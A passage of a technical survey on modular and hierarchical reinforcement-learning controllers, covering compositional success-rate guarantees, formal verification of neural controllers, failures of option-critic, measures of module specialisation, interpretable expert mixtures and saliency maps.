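### What a repair does to earlier inspections

T-STAR makes the chain work better but makes its parts less independent. Every skill keeps training, so its earlier standalone tests no longer apply. An engineer can run the tests again, but the rewards are also harder to interpret, because part of each one is now the output of a neural network trained on a different skill's successes. If an engineer replaces the third skill, the second may still be trained to reach states that suited the old one.

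Policy sequencing can invalidate fewer test results if the engineer works through the chain once, from start to finish, and freezes each skill before starting the next. Each skill then depends only on the ones before it. After changing Reach, the engineer would have to test Grasp and Lift again, but changing Lift would leave the results for Reach and Grasp valid.

ViSkill does not change the skills, so earlier test results still describe the networks in use. An inspector can also log the target that each skill receives. But the chaining policy may often choose targets that were rare in the original tests, so it makes sense to repeat the tests with the targets it chooses. As with any neural selector, the log doesn't show why the policy chose them.

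The value function could help to trace failures. Huang and colleagues collected three groups of 25 attempts, with low, middling and high values, and found that the success rates were close to the function's estimates. In one low-value attempt, the tool had poor contact with the block at the end of the first skill, and the hand-over then failed. Someone reading only a log of failures would attribute this one to the hand-over, but a log of values would show that the chance of success was already low when the first skill ended.

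### From tests of the parts to a minimum for the whole

These repairs can raise a chain's success rate, but the engineer still has to run the chain to measure it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate a minimum success rate from the parts.

They give each skill $c$ an entry set $\mathcal{I}_c$, an exit set $\mathcal{F}_c$, a policy $\pi_c$ and a time limit $T_c$. The subtask specification requires the skill to reach its exit set within the time limit with probability at least $p_c$, from every state in its entry set:

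$$\Pr(\text{reach } \mathcal{F}_c \text{ within } T_c \text{ steps} \mid \text{start in } s,\ \pi_c) \ge p_c \quad \text{for every } s \in \mathcal{I}_c$$

The skills must also fit together. Neary and colleagues call a set of skills composable if, for every pair $i$ and $j$,

$$\mathcal{F}_i \subseteq \mathcal{I}_j \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{F}_i \cap \mathcal{I}_j = \emptyset$$

If a skill's exit set overlaps any skill's entry set, that entry set must contain the whole exit set. The same skills can then start from every state in the exit set, so it doesn't matter exactly where the skill stops.

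In the furniture example, suppose the first skill's exit set is "the first leg is attached", and the second skill's entry set also requires the other legs to be within 2 cm of their standard positions. Only some states in the exit set meet that requirement, so the skills fail this condition and are not composable. An engineer can discover this by comparing the two descriptions before the arm moves. She could then add "the other legs are still in place" to the exit set, or train the second skill to accept legs outside that range.

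Next, Neary and colleagues build a small map of the task, which they call the high-level model. They group all the states from which the same skills can start into one point, then add a point for the goal and another for failure. Running skill $c$ leads with probability $p_c$ to the point that contains the skill's exit set, and with probability $1-p_c$ to failure. The map leaves out what happens while a skill is running.

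Their Theorem 1 connects the map to the real task. Let $\mu$ be the selector's rule for choosing skills. If the skills are composable and all of them meet their specifications, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{task}}(\text{reach the target} \mid \mu, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_k) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\text{map}}(\text{reach the goal} \mid \mu)$$

The controller reaches its target at least as often as the map predicts.

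We can prove this one skill at a time. The first skill succeeds with probability at least $p_1$. If it succeeds, it stops in its exit set, and every state there is also in the second skill's entry set, so the second skill then succeeds with probability at least $p_2$. Both therefore succeed with probability at least $p_1p_2$, and the same argument extends to longer chains. If the selector can take several routes to the goal, their probabilities add up.

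Unlike the earlier calculation from the average standalone rates of Reach, Grasp and Lift, this multiplication does not assume that failures are independent. The first skill may well affect how the second one performs, but it can't push the second skill's success rate below $p_2$, which is the minimum over every possible start.

### Dividing a requirement among the skills

An engineer usually starts from a requirement for the whole task, such as success in 95% of attempts, and has to decide how much to demand of each skill. Neary and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. If $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, they solve

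$$\min_{p,\,x} \sum_c p_c$$

subject to

$$\sum_c x(s,c) = \mathbb{1}[s = \text{start}] + \sum_{(s',c') \to s} x(s',c')\,p_{c'} \quad \text{for every point } s \text{ except goal and failure}$$

$$\sum_{(s',c') \to \text{goal}} x(s',c')\,p_{c'} \ge 1-\delta, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le p_c \le 1$$

The variable $x(s,c)$ is the expected number of times the controller starts skill $c$ from point $s$ on the map. The first constraint makes the controller leave each point as often as it arrives there. The second requires it to reach the goal with probability at least $1-\delta$. The solution gives a rule for choosing skills and the lowest total of success rates that meets the requirement.

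If two skills run in a row and the requirement is 0.95, each needs about 0.975. The sum also favours routes with few skills, however difficult, because the program has no information about difficulty at first.

The algorithm gets that information from tests. It trains the skill furthest below its required rate, tests it and solves the problem again. Once a skill has used up its training budget, the algorithm can't require a success rate higher than the one measured. If no solution remains, the algorithm reports that the task is infeasible.

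Neary and colleagues tried this in a simulated labyrinth with 12 skills, each for crossing a room. The agent had to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95, and touching lava counted as failure. Each movement had a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one. The algorithm first chose a route of four skills, straight down through the rooms with lava, and trained only those four. The skill for the upper lava room needed a success rate of 0.97, but after 500,000 training steps it had reached only 0.88.

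This route could not achieve a success rate above 0.88, however much the other three skills improved, so the algorithm switched to a longer route that avoids the lava. The new route has five skills, each with a required success rate of about 0.99, which gives about 0.95 for the whole route ($0.99^5$). The controller met the requirement after roughly 1.5 million training steps in all, which took about 25 minutes on a laptop. A flat policy took about 30 million steps. Neary and colleagues say this comparison isn't fair, because they gave the entry and exit sets only to the divided controller.

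An inspector can see that this selector avoids the lava rooms because the route through them needed a skill with a 0.97 probability of success, and the trained skill reached only 0.88. She could not see that reason by inspecting a neural selector. In either case, she would still not know why the skill's network kept touching the lava.

The method also worked when the agent saw only small images of its surroundings. In this version, the lava skill reached 0.94, which put the predicted rate for the whole route at 0.91. The algorithm again changed its plan. In a third version, the controller rolled a ball through a labyrinth simulated with realistic physics. It met the requirement after 450,000 steps, while a flat policy had still not met it after 13 million.

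The last experiment used four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. The first took 150,000 training steps. In the second, the algorithm reused two skills and trained one. For the fourth, it had already trained every skill it needed, so it could predict, without taking a step in that labyrinth, that the controller would meet the requirement.

### How many tests this takes

Long chains need very reliable skills. Ten skills that each succeed at a rate of 0.95 guarantee a success rate of only $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60, for the whole chain. To guarantee 0.95 for the chain, each skill needs a success rate of $0.95^{1/10}$, or about 0.995.

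Testing for such a high success rate takes many attempts. A skill whose true rate is just below 0.995 has a probability of about $0.995^n$ of succeeding $n$ times in a row. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which requires 598 attempts without a failure. If one attempt fails, the engineer needs about 950 in total. These numbers apply to one starting state, or to one fixed distribution of starting states.

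The next table shows how the amount of testing grows with the length of the chain when the whole chain must succeed at a rate of 0.95. It uses unrounded rates, so its figure for ten skills is slightly below 598.

| Skills in the chain | Total if each succeeds at 0.95 | Rate each skill needs | Failure-free tests per skill | Tests in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.975 | 117 | 234 |
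| 5 | 0.77 | 0.990 | 293 | 1,465 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.995 | 585 | 5,850 |

Even this many tests is too few for full confidence in the longer chains. If the engineer is 95% confident in each of ten conclusions, confidence that all ten are right may be as low as 50%. To be 95% confident in all ten, the engineer needs nearly 1,060 failure-free tests per skill.

By contrast, an engineer who tests the whole chain needs only 59 failure-free attempts from its starting state, however many skills it contains. If the controller will only ever do one task, establishing its success rate by testing the parts takes much more work than testing the whole. The extra work is worthwhile when the same skills serve many tasks, as in the four labyrinths, or when testing the whole would be dangerous or impossible.

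Neary and colleagues tested each labyrinth skill 300 times, which is just enough to show a success rate of 0.99 if every attempt succeeds. But their algorithm plans with the measured rate and leaves no margin for chance. A skill that succeeds 297 times out of 300 has a measured rate of 0.99, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.974. With five such skills in a row, the guaranteed success rate would be only 0.88. In the experiments, the predictions closely matched the measured success of the whole controller. This is good evidence that the method works for planning, but it is weaker than the theorem's guarantee, which needs the true minimum rates.

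### Conditions that the tests may not meet

The theorem requires each skill's success rate from its worst entry state, but random tests measure the average over entry states. Suppose a skill has 20 entry states, and it always succeeds from 19 of them and succeeds 80% of the time from the other. Its average success rate is 99%, so it would fail about three times in 300 random tests. But if the previous skill always stops in that other state, the skill will succeed only 80% of the time when chained.

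Testing every entry state is possible in a small grid. In the rolling-ball version, an entry set contains every position within half a metre of a given point, at any speed up to half a metre per second. There are infinitely many such states, and Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their samples give only a rough estimate of the minimum.

An entry set can also contain states that nobody thought about. For example, the entry set "the robot is at the doorway" includes states in which the battery is almost empty. If every test starts with a full battery, the measured rate does not apply to the last room of a long trip.

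For a single chain, the average is the right number if the tests start from the states where the previous skill actually ended, as they did for the robot arm. But the engineer has to test the skill again if she uses it elsewhere.

The theorem also assumes that the controller always recognises when a skill has reached its exit set. In the version with images, Neary and colleagues assumed this recognition rather than training a network to do it. On a real robot, a detector that uses camera images might wrongly indicate that the gripper is holding a cube. The next skill would then start outside its entry set, where its specification doesn't apply. If the detector had a 99% chance of being right at each of ten hand-overs, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 90% chance of being right at all ten. The detector therefore needs its own tests.

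A third assumption is that the environment stays the same. The labyrinth rates apply to movements that go wrong 10% of the time, so a more slippery floor would call for new tests. Moving skills between labyrinths worked because the rooms were identical and each skill used positions measured from the entrance of its own room. Huang and colleagues attribute the surgical robot's failures to differences between the simulator and the real machine.

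The guarantee covers only what the specification mentions. The labyrinth agent has to avoid lava because touching it counts as failure. Without that rule, a skill that crossed the lava could have passed. Similarly, a robot arm could scratch the table in every attempt and still have a perfect success rate for lifting cubes.

The composability condition catches some of these side effects. If the first furniture skill scatters the other legs, the second skill's entry set can exclude that state. But no later skill needs an unscratched table, so no entry set would exclude a scratched one. The method can handle more complicated requirements, such as rules about the order of events, but a person still has to think of each one and write it down.

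### Proving what the networks will do

A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every possible start, which sampling cannot do. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) checks sequences of neural networks that each steer a simulated drone towards one region. A task might be to visit two regions in any order without entering two others on the way.

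The method starts with a set of possible positions and speeds for the drone. After each step, it calculates a set that contains every state the drone could be in. The first network passes if these sets all avoid the forbidden regions and the last one is entirely inside the target region. That last set becomes the starting set for the second network. In one example, the first network brought every starting state into its target region in three steps, and the second network did the same for the next region in another three.

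This solves two of the problems with sampling. The result covers the worst start as well as the average one, and the method calculates where the first skill ends instead of relying on a description of its exit set. But the result for the second network holds only when it runs after the first. If the engineer changes the order, she has to repeat the calculation, whereas the specifications of Neary and colleagues still apply in any composable sequence.

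The exact sets are too hard to compute, so the method uses larger sets that certainly contain them. A larger set may touch a forbidden region that the drone would never enter, so the method can reject a safe sequence. It will not approve an unsafe one as long as the equations for the drone are right. In these tests, the equations were known and linear, and the drone's state consisted of six numbers. Each network had two hidden layers of 30 units, with 900 connections between them, compared with 65,536 in each of the arm's skills.

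Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, extended the method to robots with unknown equations and random disturbances. They need a simulator and an upper limit on the disturbance. At each step, they simulate a sample of states, draw a boundary around the results and add a margin. The boundary contains all the possible states with probability at least $1-\delta_M$, where $\delta_M$ gets smaller as the sample grows. Over a run of $F$ steps, the guarantee is

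$$(1-\delta_M)^F$$

The probabilities now multiply once per time step instead of once per skill. For a guarantee of 0.95 over 100 steps, each boundary must be right with a probability of about 0.9995.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) explains why proofs about larger networks are difficult. The simplest way to check a controller over time is to make one copy of its network for each step and analyse all the copies together. Checking even one copy is NP-complete for common types of network, so no known method is fast in every case.

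They avoid the copies by training a second network, called a certificate, which gives every state $s$ a number $V(s)$. A verification program then checks three conditions:

- $V(s)$ is at most $\beta$ in every starting state.
- $V(s)$ is at least $\alpha$ in every unsafe state, where $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$.
- From any state with $V(s) \le \beta$ that is not yet a goal, the controller's next step lowers $V$ by at least $\epsilon$.

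The value of $V$ starts at $\beta$ or below and keeps falling, so it never reaches $\alpha$ and the controller never enters an unsafe state. If $V$ has a lowest possible value, it can't fall forever, so the controller must reach a goal. If $\beta$ is 10, the lowest value is 0 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, this takes at most 100 steps. The program can therefore prove a property of the whole run by checking one step at a time.

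Mandal and colleagues used this method on a spacecraft controller. For larger sets of states, they trained a series of certificates separately and verified them together. Both the controller and the certificates still have to be small enough for the verification program to handle. Dividing a task into skills could help, because each network would have less to do and might need fewer units, but only if the designers give each skill a smaller network than they would give a flat policy.

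## Skills that a network forms by itself during joint training

In most of the controllers so far, somebody had to define the skills before training could begin. Joint training would save that work. The designer supplies several untrained modules and a reward for the whole task, and each module's function is learned during training. An inspector then watches what the modules do and names them. This only works if the modules learn distinct functions, which often doesn't happen.

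### Learning options from one reward

The best-known method is option-critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017. The designer chooses little beyond the number of options. Option-critic uses the reward of the whole task to train the policy of each option $o$, its stopping rule (the termination condition $\beta$ of Sutton and colleagues) and the selector. The designer doesn't specify what an option should achieve, so an inspector has no exit set to test it against.

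Training relies on two estimates. $Q_\Omega(s,o)$ is the reward the controller can expect if it runs option $o$ from state $s$, and $Q_U(s,o,a)$ is the same estimate if the option begins with action $a$. When $Q_U$ is higher than $Q_\Omega$, the action is better than what the option usually does there, so training makes it more likely. For the stopping rule, training compares the current option with the best one available:

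$$A_\Omega(s,o) = Q_\Omega(s,o) - \max_{o'} Q_\Omega(s,o')$$

An option's value minus the value of the best option is zero for the best option and negative for every other. Training raises an option's probability of stopping wherever this difference is negative, and nothing lowers that probability.

*Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) lists three ways that joint training of options can fail. One option may take over, because the selector picks whichever option looks best early on and only that option gets trained. Options may shrink to single actions as their stopping probabilities rise. Several options may also become alike, since they all learn from the same reward and any of them could solve the task alone.

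If one option is always chosen, the inspector's log shows the same label from start to finish. If options last a single step, the labels may change at every step. If the options have become alike, the log can look normal, with labels that change at plausible intervals, even though the behaviour stays the same.

Kamat and Precup add a bonus to the reward when the options' action probabilities differ. They also change the stopping rule so that options tend to stop in states where they differ more than usual. On simulated walking robots, ordinary option-critic relied on one of its two options, whereas the new version kept using both and scored higher. The new version learned more slowly at first because it had to train two options instead of one.

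However, the bonus rewards any difference between skills, including one between two styles of walking that people would not name separately. NEXUS instead gives each skill its own reward, so the designer again has to do some of the work.

### What the extra options contribute

In the original demonstration of option-critic, an agent in a grid of four rooms reached the goal faster when it had more options. This may be because options can last for several steps. Liu and Jing (2026) tested that explanation in *When Do Options Help?* by forcing every option to stop after one step.

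Each condition had 350 agents, and every attempt ended after 1,000 steps. In a version with a penalty of 1 per step, agents with a learned stopping rule needed an average of 962.5 steps with one option and 117.4 with eight. When every option was forced to stop after a single step, the averages were 963.2 and 122.5, so the benefit of extra options was almost the same.

Liu and Jing also give a mathematical reason. Training pushes the stopping rule towards continuing only when the current option is worth more than the best choice available. If the selector and the stopping rule use the same estimates, no option can be worth more than the best one, so the rule always stops. The stopping rule can also prevent the selector from exploring options that look worse. In a simplified problem with two options of two actions each, they prove that blocking exploration in this way can lose at least 15,600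 units of reward over a million steps, while always stopping loses less than 890. This is a worst case, and they also give an example in which the learned rule does better than always stopping.

They conclude in their abstract that the learned stopping rule "contributes nothing", but "no reliable benefit" would be a fairer summary of their measurements. With the original reward, which the agent gets only at the goal, the learned rule reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options and increased it by 11% to 37% with eight. This held in all five versions of the grid.

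### Options that stop learning

Liu and Jing trace the benefit of extra options to a fault inside each option. Option-critic's original settings multiply every estimated advantage of an action by 250 before converting it into a probability. Suppose four actions are equally likely and one of them appears better by just 0.008. After one update its probability is

$$\frac{e^{250 \times 0.008}}{e^{250 \times 0.008} + 3} = \frac{e^2}{e^2+3} \approx 0.71$$

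An apparent advantage of 0.032 raises an action's probability to about 0.999. The option then hardly ever selects the other actions, and further updates to the favoured one are close to zero, so the option stays stuck with whichever action happened to look good first.

Liu and Jing call a state "necrotic" for an option if the option has settled there on an action that no optimal policy would take. In the version with a penalty for each step, about 59% of states were necrotic for a typical option, however many options the agent had. But the share of states that were necrotic for every option fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. Liu and Jing conclude that extra options help because they rarely all fail in the same state.

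A short calculation suggests something even less flattering. The grid has 103 cells besides the goal. In 65 of them, two of the four directions lead closer to the goal, and in the other 38 only one does. Suppose each option picked a random direction for every cell and never changed it. It would be wrong with probability 1/2 in the 65 cells and 3/4 in the 38. All $K$ options would be wrong in this share of cells:

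$$\frac{65\left(\tfrac12\right)^K + 38\left(\tfrac34\right)^K}{103}$$

The table compares this formula with measurements from a version in which the agent jumps to a random cell half the time. The last column gives the share of cells where the selector ranks a wrong option highest even though a right one is available.

| Options | Average steps | All options wrong, measured | All options wrong, if random | Selector misses a right option |
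|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 959.5 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 875.8 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 509.4 | 15.5% | 15.6% | 32.9% |
| 8 | 220.5 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 42.7% |

The match is almost exact, so the options in this version seem to have learned next to nothing. Liu and Jing thought that the options failed together somewhat more often than chance because their calculation treated all cells as equally hard. By that calculation, eight independent options with an error rate of 59.4% would all fail in only 1.5% of cells. The cells with only one right direction account for the whole difference between that figure and the observed one.

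The useful learning must therefore have happened in the selector. With eight options, it chose one with a correct direction in 53.4% of cells, against 40.8% for a random choice. When options stop after every step, the selector is in effect a flat policy, and the options only translate its option numbers into directions. An inspector looking for a skill in "Option 5" would therefore find only noise.

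The result is less extreme with the original reward, where a single option needed an average of 307 steps, so it had learned something. Liu and Jing trained agents with this reward for 500 episodes, copied each one, and trained both copies for another 500. One copy continued as before, while the other took a random action 10% of the time so it could discover that an action it favoured was wrong. In the final test, without these random actions, the unchanged copies with one option needed 306.7 steps and the exploring copies needed 55.4, with all 350 exploring copies doing better.

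With eight options, the unchanged copies needed 56.4 steps, about as many as a single option with exploration. Adding exploration to the copies no longer helped, and raised the number slightly to 60.4. This agrees with Nachum and colleagues' finding that much of the benefit of hierarchy comes from exploration. Neural versions of option-critic behaved similarly in two continuous worlds. With one option they used nearly all of their 1,000 steps, but random exploration reduced this to 250 to 300.

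A rising performance curve is therefore not evidence that new options have become new skills.

### Collapse and specialisation

These failures are easier to compare with a measure of how modules divide the work. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, designed several and tested them on artificial tasks where the right division was known. In the simplest task, a network receives two numbers and a rule, and has to combine the numbers as the rule requires:

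$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

Here $c$ is the rule, and each rule has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The researchers used $R$ equally common rules and gave the network $R$ modules. Ideally, each module would learn one rule.

Collapse means that some modules do little or no work. One measure looks at the least active module:

$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is module $m$'s share of the total activity. The result is 0 if all modules are equally busy and 1 if at least one is idle.

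Specialisation means that different modules handle different rules. One measure uses the mutual information between modules and rules, $I(m;r)$, which is how much knowing the rule helps to predict the active module:

$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}$$

Here 0 means perfect specialisation and 1 means none. The next table applies both measures to a controller with four modules and four rules.

| Division of work | Collapse $C_W$ | Lack of specialisation $S$ |
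|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module is idle and another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module handles everything | 1 | 1 |
| All modules are equally active for every rule | 0 | 1 |

The last row matters most to an inspector. Every module is active, so a plot of activity would look well balanced, but no module has a distinct function.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks with between 2 and 32 rules. Modular networks generally beat undivided ones, but often only by a small margin. When there were many rules, networks with the correct division built in did much better, but joint training didn't find that division. Collapse and poor specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew, and remained even when the rule alone determined which module was active.

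These were prediction tasks, so the results don't show how often controllers fail in the same way. The measures also require someone to know the right division into skills. For a robot arm, an engineer could label recordings as reaching, grasping or lifting and use those labels as the rules, but she would then have chosen the skills herself.

### Separate wiring, shared work

An alternative is to look at the connections. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that two groups of neurons take on separate functions only when there are very few links between them, so moderate sparsity is not enough.

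The researchers built two subnetworks of 100 neurons and gave each an image of a different handwritten digit. The whole network had to output the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. Each subnetwork could therefore specialise in its own digit and signal to the other only whether that digit was odd or even. They varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the two subnetworks, from a single connection in each direction to all 10,000.

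A standard measure of how separate the wiring is, called $Q$, takes a simple form here:

$$Q = \frac12 \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

It is 0 when every neuron is connected to every other and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the links between the subnetworks disappear.

The researchers then measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small output layer to see which digits each subnetwork could identify, searched for the 5% of weights most useful for identifying each digit, and checked whether a subnetwork's activity stayed the same when only the other digit changed. By the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when $p$ fell below 0.01, which is fewer than 100 connections in each direction. By the second, it rose substantially once $p$ fell to about 0.11.

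Béna and Goodman found little or no specialisation at $Q = 0.35$, even though more than 80% of the possible cross-connections are missing at that level and a diagram would show two clear clusters. A wiring diagram is therefore weak evidence about what each part of the network does. Separately trained skills such as Reach and Grasp avoid this particular problem because their networks have no connections to each other. One skill can influence the next only through the state in which it leaves the robot.

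### Growing modules inside a policy

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) made ordinary policy networks separate into parts and tested what the parts do. Their agents moved around small grids, some with moving obstacles and one with two keys to choose between. Each policy had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

The method gives every neuron a position on an imaginary sheet and penalises long connections:

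$$L = \lambda \sum_{i,j} \log\!\big(1 + (d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}|\big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of a connection, $d_{ij}$ is its length, $d_s$ is a constant that adjusts the effect of length, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, one strong connection gets a smaller penalty than two weak ones with the same total weight. If the factor in front of $|w_{ij}|$ is 1, for example, two weights of 1 give a penalty of $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, while one weight of 2 gives $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Training therefore keeps a few strong, short connections and removes most of the others. The program also occasionally swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens important connections.

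Next, a program looks for groups of neurons using a standard algorithm for finding clusters in networks. It then merges neighbouring groups if this makes them better isolated or a closer match to which neurons are active together. The second criterion helps because, as the digit networks showed, wiring alone can give a misleading picture of the groups.

The groups turned out to correspond to directions of movement. In a flat grid, one module handled left and right and another handled up and down. The modules work at the same time, much like the separate leg and arm networks that a designer might give a two-legged robot. They don't take turns as Reach and Grasp do, so there is no selector or hand-over to log.

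Soligo and colleagues tested this by replacing all the weights in a module with −50, which should disable it. This cut forward and backward movements by 83% in one network, and up and down movements by 95% in another. These figures are a little weaker as evidence than they look, because a module can include the outputs for its own movements, and large negative weights may push those outputs down directly. More convincingly, the share of actions that led to failure did not rise in the grids with obstacles, so the remaining module could evidently still avoid obstacles.

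Reversing the sign of every weight did more damage than disabling the module. In the three-dimensional grid, reversing the signs cut average reward by 73%, compared with 36% for disabling. We would expect this if the module controls a direction, because the agent would move the wrong way along it instead of staying still.

When modules first appeared, the separation had lowered the average reward by 11.4% in the flat obstacle grid, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the grid with keys. Training also took 17% longer, but the networks had at least about 90% fewer weights.

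In the game Pong, the method produced only one module, but so few connections were left that a reader could still find a flaw without naming any skills. The network relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. The paddle was a good guide during training because the opponent always follows the ball, but it would mislead the agent against an opponent that played differently. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the network with only a minor loss of performance.

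### Experts short enough to write down

Even a module with a clear job can be a black box inside. In Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues' *SMoSE* (2024), both the modules and the selector are formulas. The controller has eight "experts" and, at every step, uses exactly one. Each expert multiplies the measurements of the state $s$ by a table of weights $\theta_m$ to get the forces at the joints. The selector also multiplies the measurements by weights, $\Theta$, to give every expert a score:

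$$\text{action} = \theta_m s, \qquad m = \arg\max_k\, (\Theta s)_k$$

The experts and the selector learn together from the task's reward, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. A neural network estimates future reward during training, but the finished controller doesn't need it. Training also penalizes unequal use of the experts to prevent collapse.

The table gives average scores on six simulated robots, where higher is better. The similar-sized network has roughly as many weights as all eight experts and the selector combined. The large network has at least about 70,000 weights. PPO is another standard learning algorithm, also used to train an ordinary neural network.

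| Robot | SMoSE | SAC, similar size | SAC, large | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,224 | 4,021 | 4,358 | 3,362 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,224 | 2,636 | 2,312 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,894 | 5,255 | 2,327 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,310 | 8,992 | 11,810 | 2,308 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −4.0 | −3.8 | −6.6 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 72 | 69 | 93 |

The formulas nearly match the large network on Walker and slightly beat it on Hopper, but they score far lower on Ant and Half-cheetah. Adding experts usually raises the score. On Hopper, it rose from 2,358 with three experts to 3,329 with 32, but reading 32 tables of weights takes four times as long as reading eight.

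Reacher is an arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target. Let $(x_T, y_T)$ be the position of the target, and let $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$ be the fingertip's position minus the target's. Vincze and colleagues give shortened formulas that leave out small terms. For expert 8, the score is

$$S_8 \approx -2.6\,y_T + 10.3\,\Delta_y$$

and the turning forces at the two joints are

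$$\tau_1 \approx 3.6\,x_T - 2.2\,\Delta_x, \qquad \tau_2 \approx 4.4\,\Delta_y$$

Suppose the target is at (0.10, −0.10) and the fingertip is at (0.15, 0.05), so $\Delta_x = 0.05$ and $\Delta_y = 0.15$. Expert 8 scores highest with 1.81, followed by expert 2 with 1.60 and expert 7 with 1.21, and the others all score below 0.2. Expert 8 therefore acts, with forces of 0.25 and 0.66. Unlike with the submarine in NEXUS, a person with a calculator can work out the whole decision approximately, from the choice of expert to the movement.

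The purpose of expert 8 is much harder to determine. Vincze and colleagues interpret its second force as pushing the joint away from the target, because the force grows with the distance. But the sign of a force doesn't determine which way the fingertip moves, because the same turn at the shoulder raises the fingertip when the arm points right and lowers it when the arm points left. They also suggest that another expert, which mostly seems to move away from the target, builds momentum for later steps. That is plausible, but it is a guess about how several experts work together, and the individual formulas don't show this.

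Even a short formula is easy to misread. The printed formula for expert 1 gives the first joint a force with the same sign as $x_T$, but the accompanying explanation describes the opposite direction, so one of the two must be wrong.

The experts' conditions also overlap. Experts 7 and 8 both get high scores when the fingertip is well above a low target, as do experts 1 and 3 when it is below a high one. The penalties prevent collapse by encouraging equal use, but Mittal and colleagues found that modules can be used equally without being specialised.

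To make the selector easier to interpret, Vincze and colleagues also train eight small decision trees, one for each expert, to predict when the selector will choose that expert. Unlike the trees in Wen and colleagues' controller, these don't control the robot. Because each tree makes its prediction separately, two trees may both predict that their expert will be chosen in the same state, or none may. An inspector who wants the actual reason for a choice needs to look at the scores.

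### Experts tied to example states

Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, had earlier tried to make experts something a person could look at. Each expert consists of one example state $s_i$, such as a particular pose of a hopping robot, and one action $a_i$. The controller compares the current state with all the examples and blends their actions, with nearby examples counting for more:

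$$\mu(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(s)\,a_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i(s)}, \qquad w_i(s) = c_i\, e^{-\tau \lVert s - s_i \rVert^2}$$

Each example has a learned weight $c_i$, and $\tau$ controls how quickly its influence fades with distance. The 1 in the denominator is the weight of a default action of zero. If two examples have weights of 3 and 1 after accounting for distance, the robot's action is $(3a_1 + a_2)/5$, with the default making up the remaining fifth. If the robot is far from every example, its action is almost entirely the default. An inspector can log this as a warning that the state is unfamiliar, and an ordinary policy network doesn't provide such a warning.

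The examples must be states that the robot has visited, so the training program alternates between adjusting the actions and weights in small steps, as usual, and testing other recorded states as replacements for some examples. It favours sets of examples in which each state is close to one example and far from the others, and it rejects replacements that would change the robot's behaviour too much at once.

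Across seven tasks, the method beat neural networks trained with PPO on five and networks trained with TRPO, a related algorithm, on two when it used the largest number of examples tested for each task. With the smaller sets that were easiest to inspect, it did worse than both on all seven. Ten examples were still enough for a four-legged robot to walk, using 378 numbers compared with 6,544 in the neural policy. A two-legged robot never learned to walk, even with 40 examples.

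To find out what each expert did, Akrour and colleagues put the robot in the example pose, applied the expert's action for five steps and watched. On the hopping robot, three of the ten experts provided nearly all the control. One pushed off, one turned the ankle in mid-air and one handled the landing, and a plot shows them activating in that order with every hop. Nobody had specified these roles, but a person can recognise and name them. The pattern became clear only after people removed redundant experts by hand. The extra experts seem to have helped during training, because robots that started with only three or four never learned to walk.

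Keeping the parts recognisable also depended on choosing the examples from real states. Akrour and colleagues tried training the example poses by gradient descent, like other network weights. With enough exploration, at least one of the two standard algorithms then scored higher than their method on every walking task. But some of the poses were impossible, with parts of the robot passing through each other. When the researchers watched the experts one at a time, they could no longer relate each one to how the robot moved.

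## Comparison with explaining a network after it has been trained

The readable parts of a controller described so far come from choices that people made before or during training. Someone who receives a finished network can no longer make those choices, but she can still measure how its outputs respond to its inputs, train a simpler model to copy it, or study what happens inside it. All three are post-hoc explanations, and they work on a flat policy that nobody divided into parts.

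### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map drawn over the image that a network receives, with brighter areas where the image has more influence on the output. One common way to make it is to blur a small region, run the network again and measure the change. If $z(x)$ is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions for image $x$, and $x_i$ is the same image with region $i$ blurred, the saliency of that region is

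$$S_i = \tfrac12 \lVert z(x) - z(x_i) \rVert^2$$

A saliency map shows that a region matters, but not how the network uses it. Suppose the scores for left, right and stay are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 0.8, 1.6 and 0.5. The saliency of the ball is then $\tfrac12(1.2^2 + 0.6^2) = 0.9$, and the highest-scoring action changes from left to right. If blurring had instead raised the score for left by 1.2 and lowered the score for right by 0.6, the saliency would still be 0.9, but left would have remained the highest-scoring action by a wider margin.

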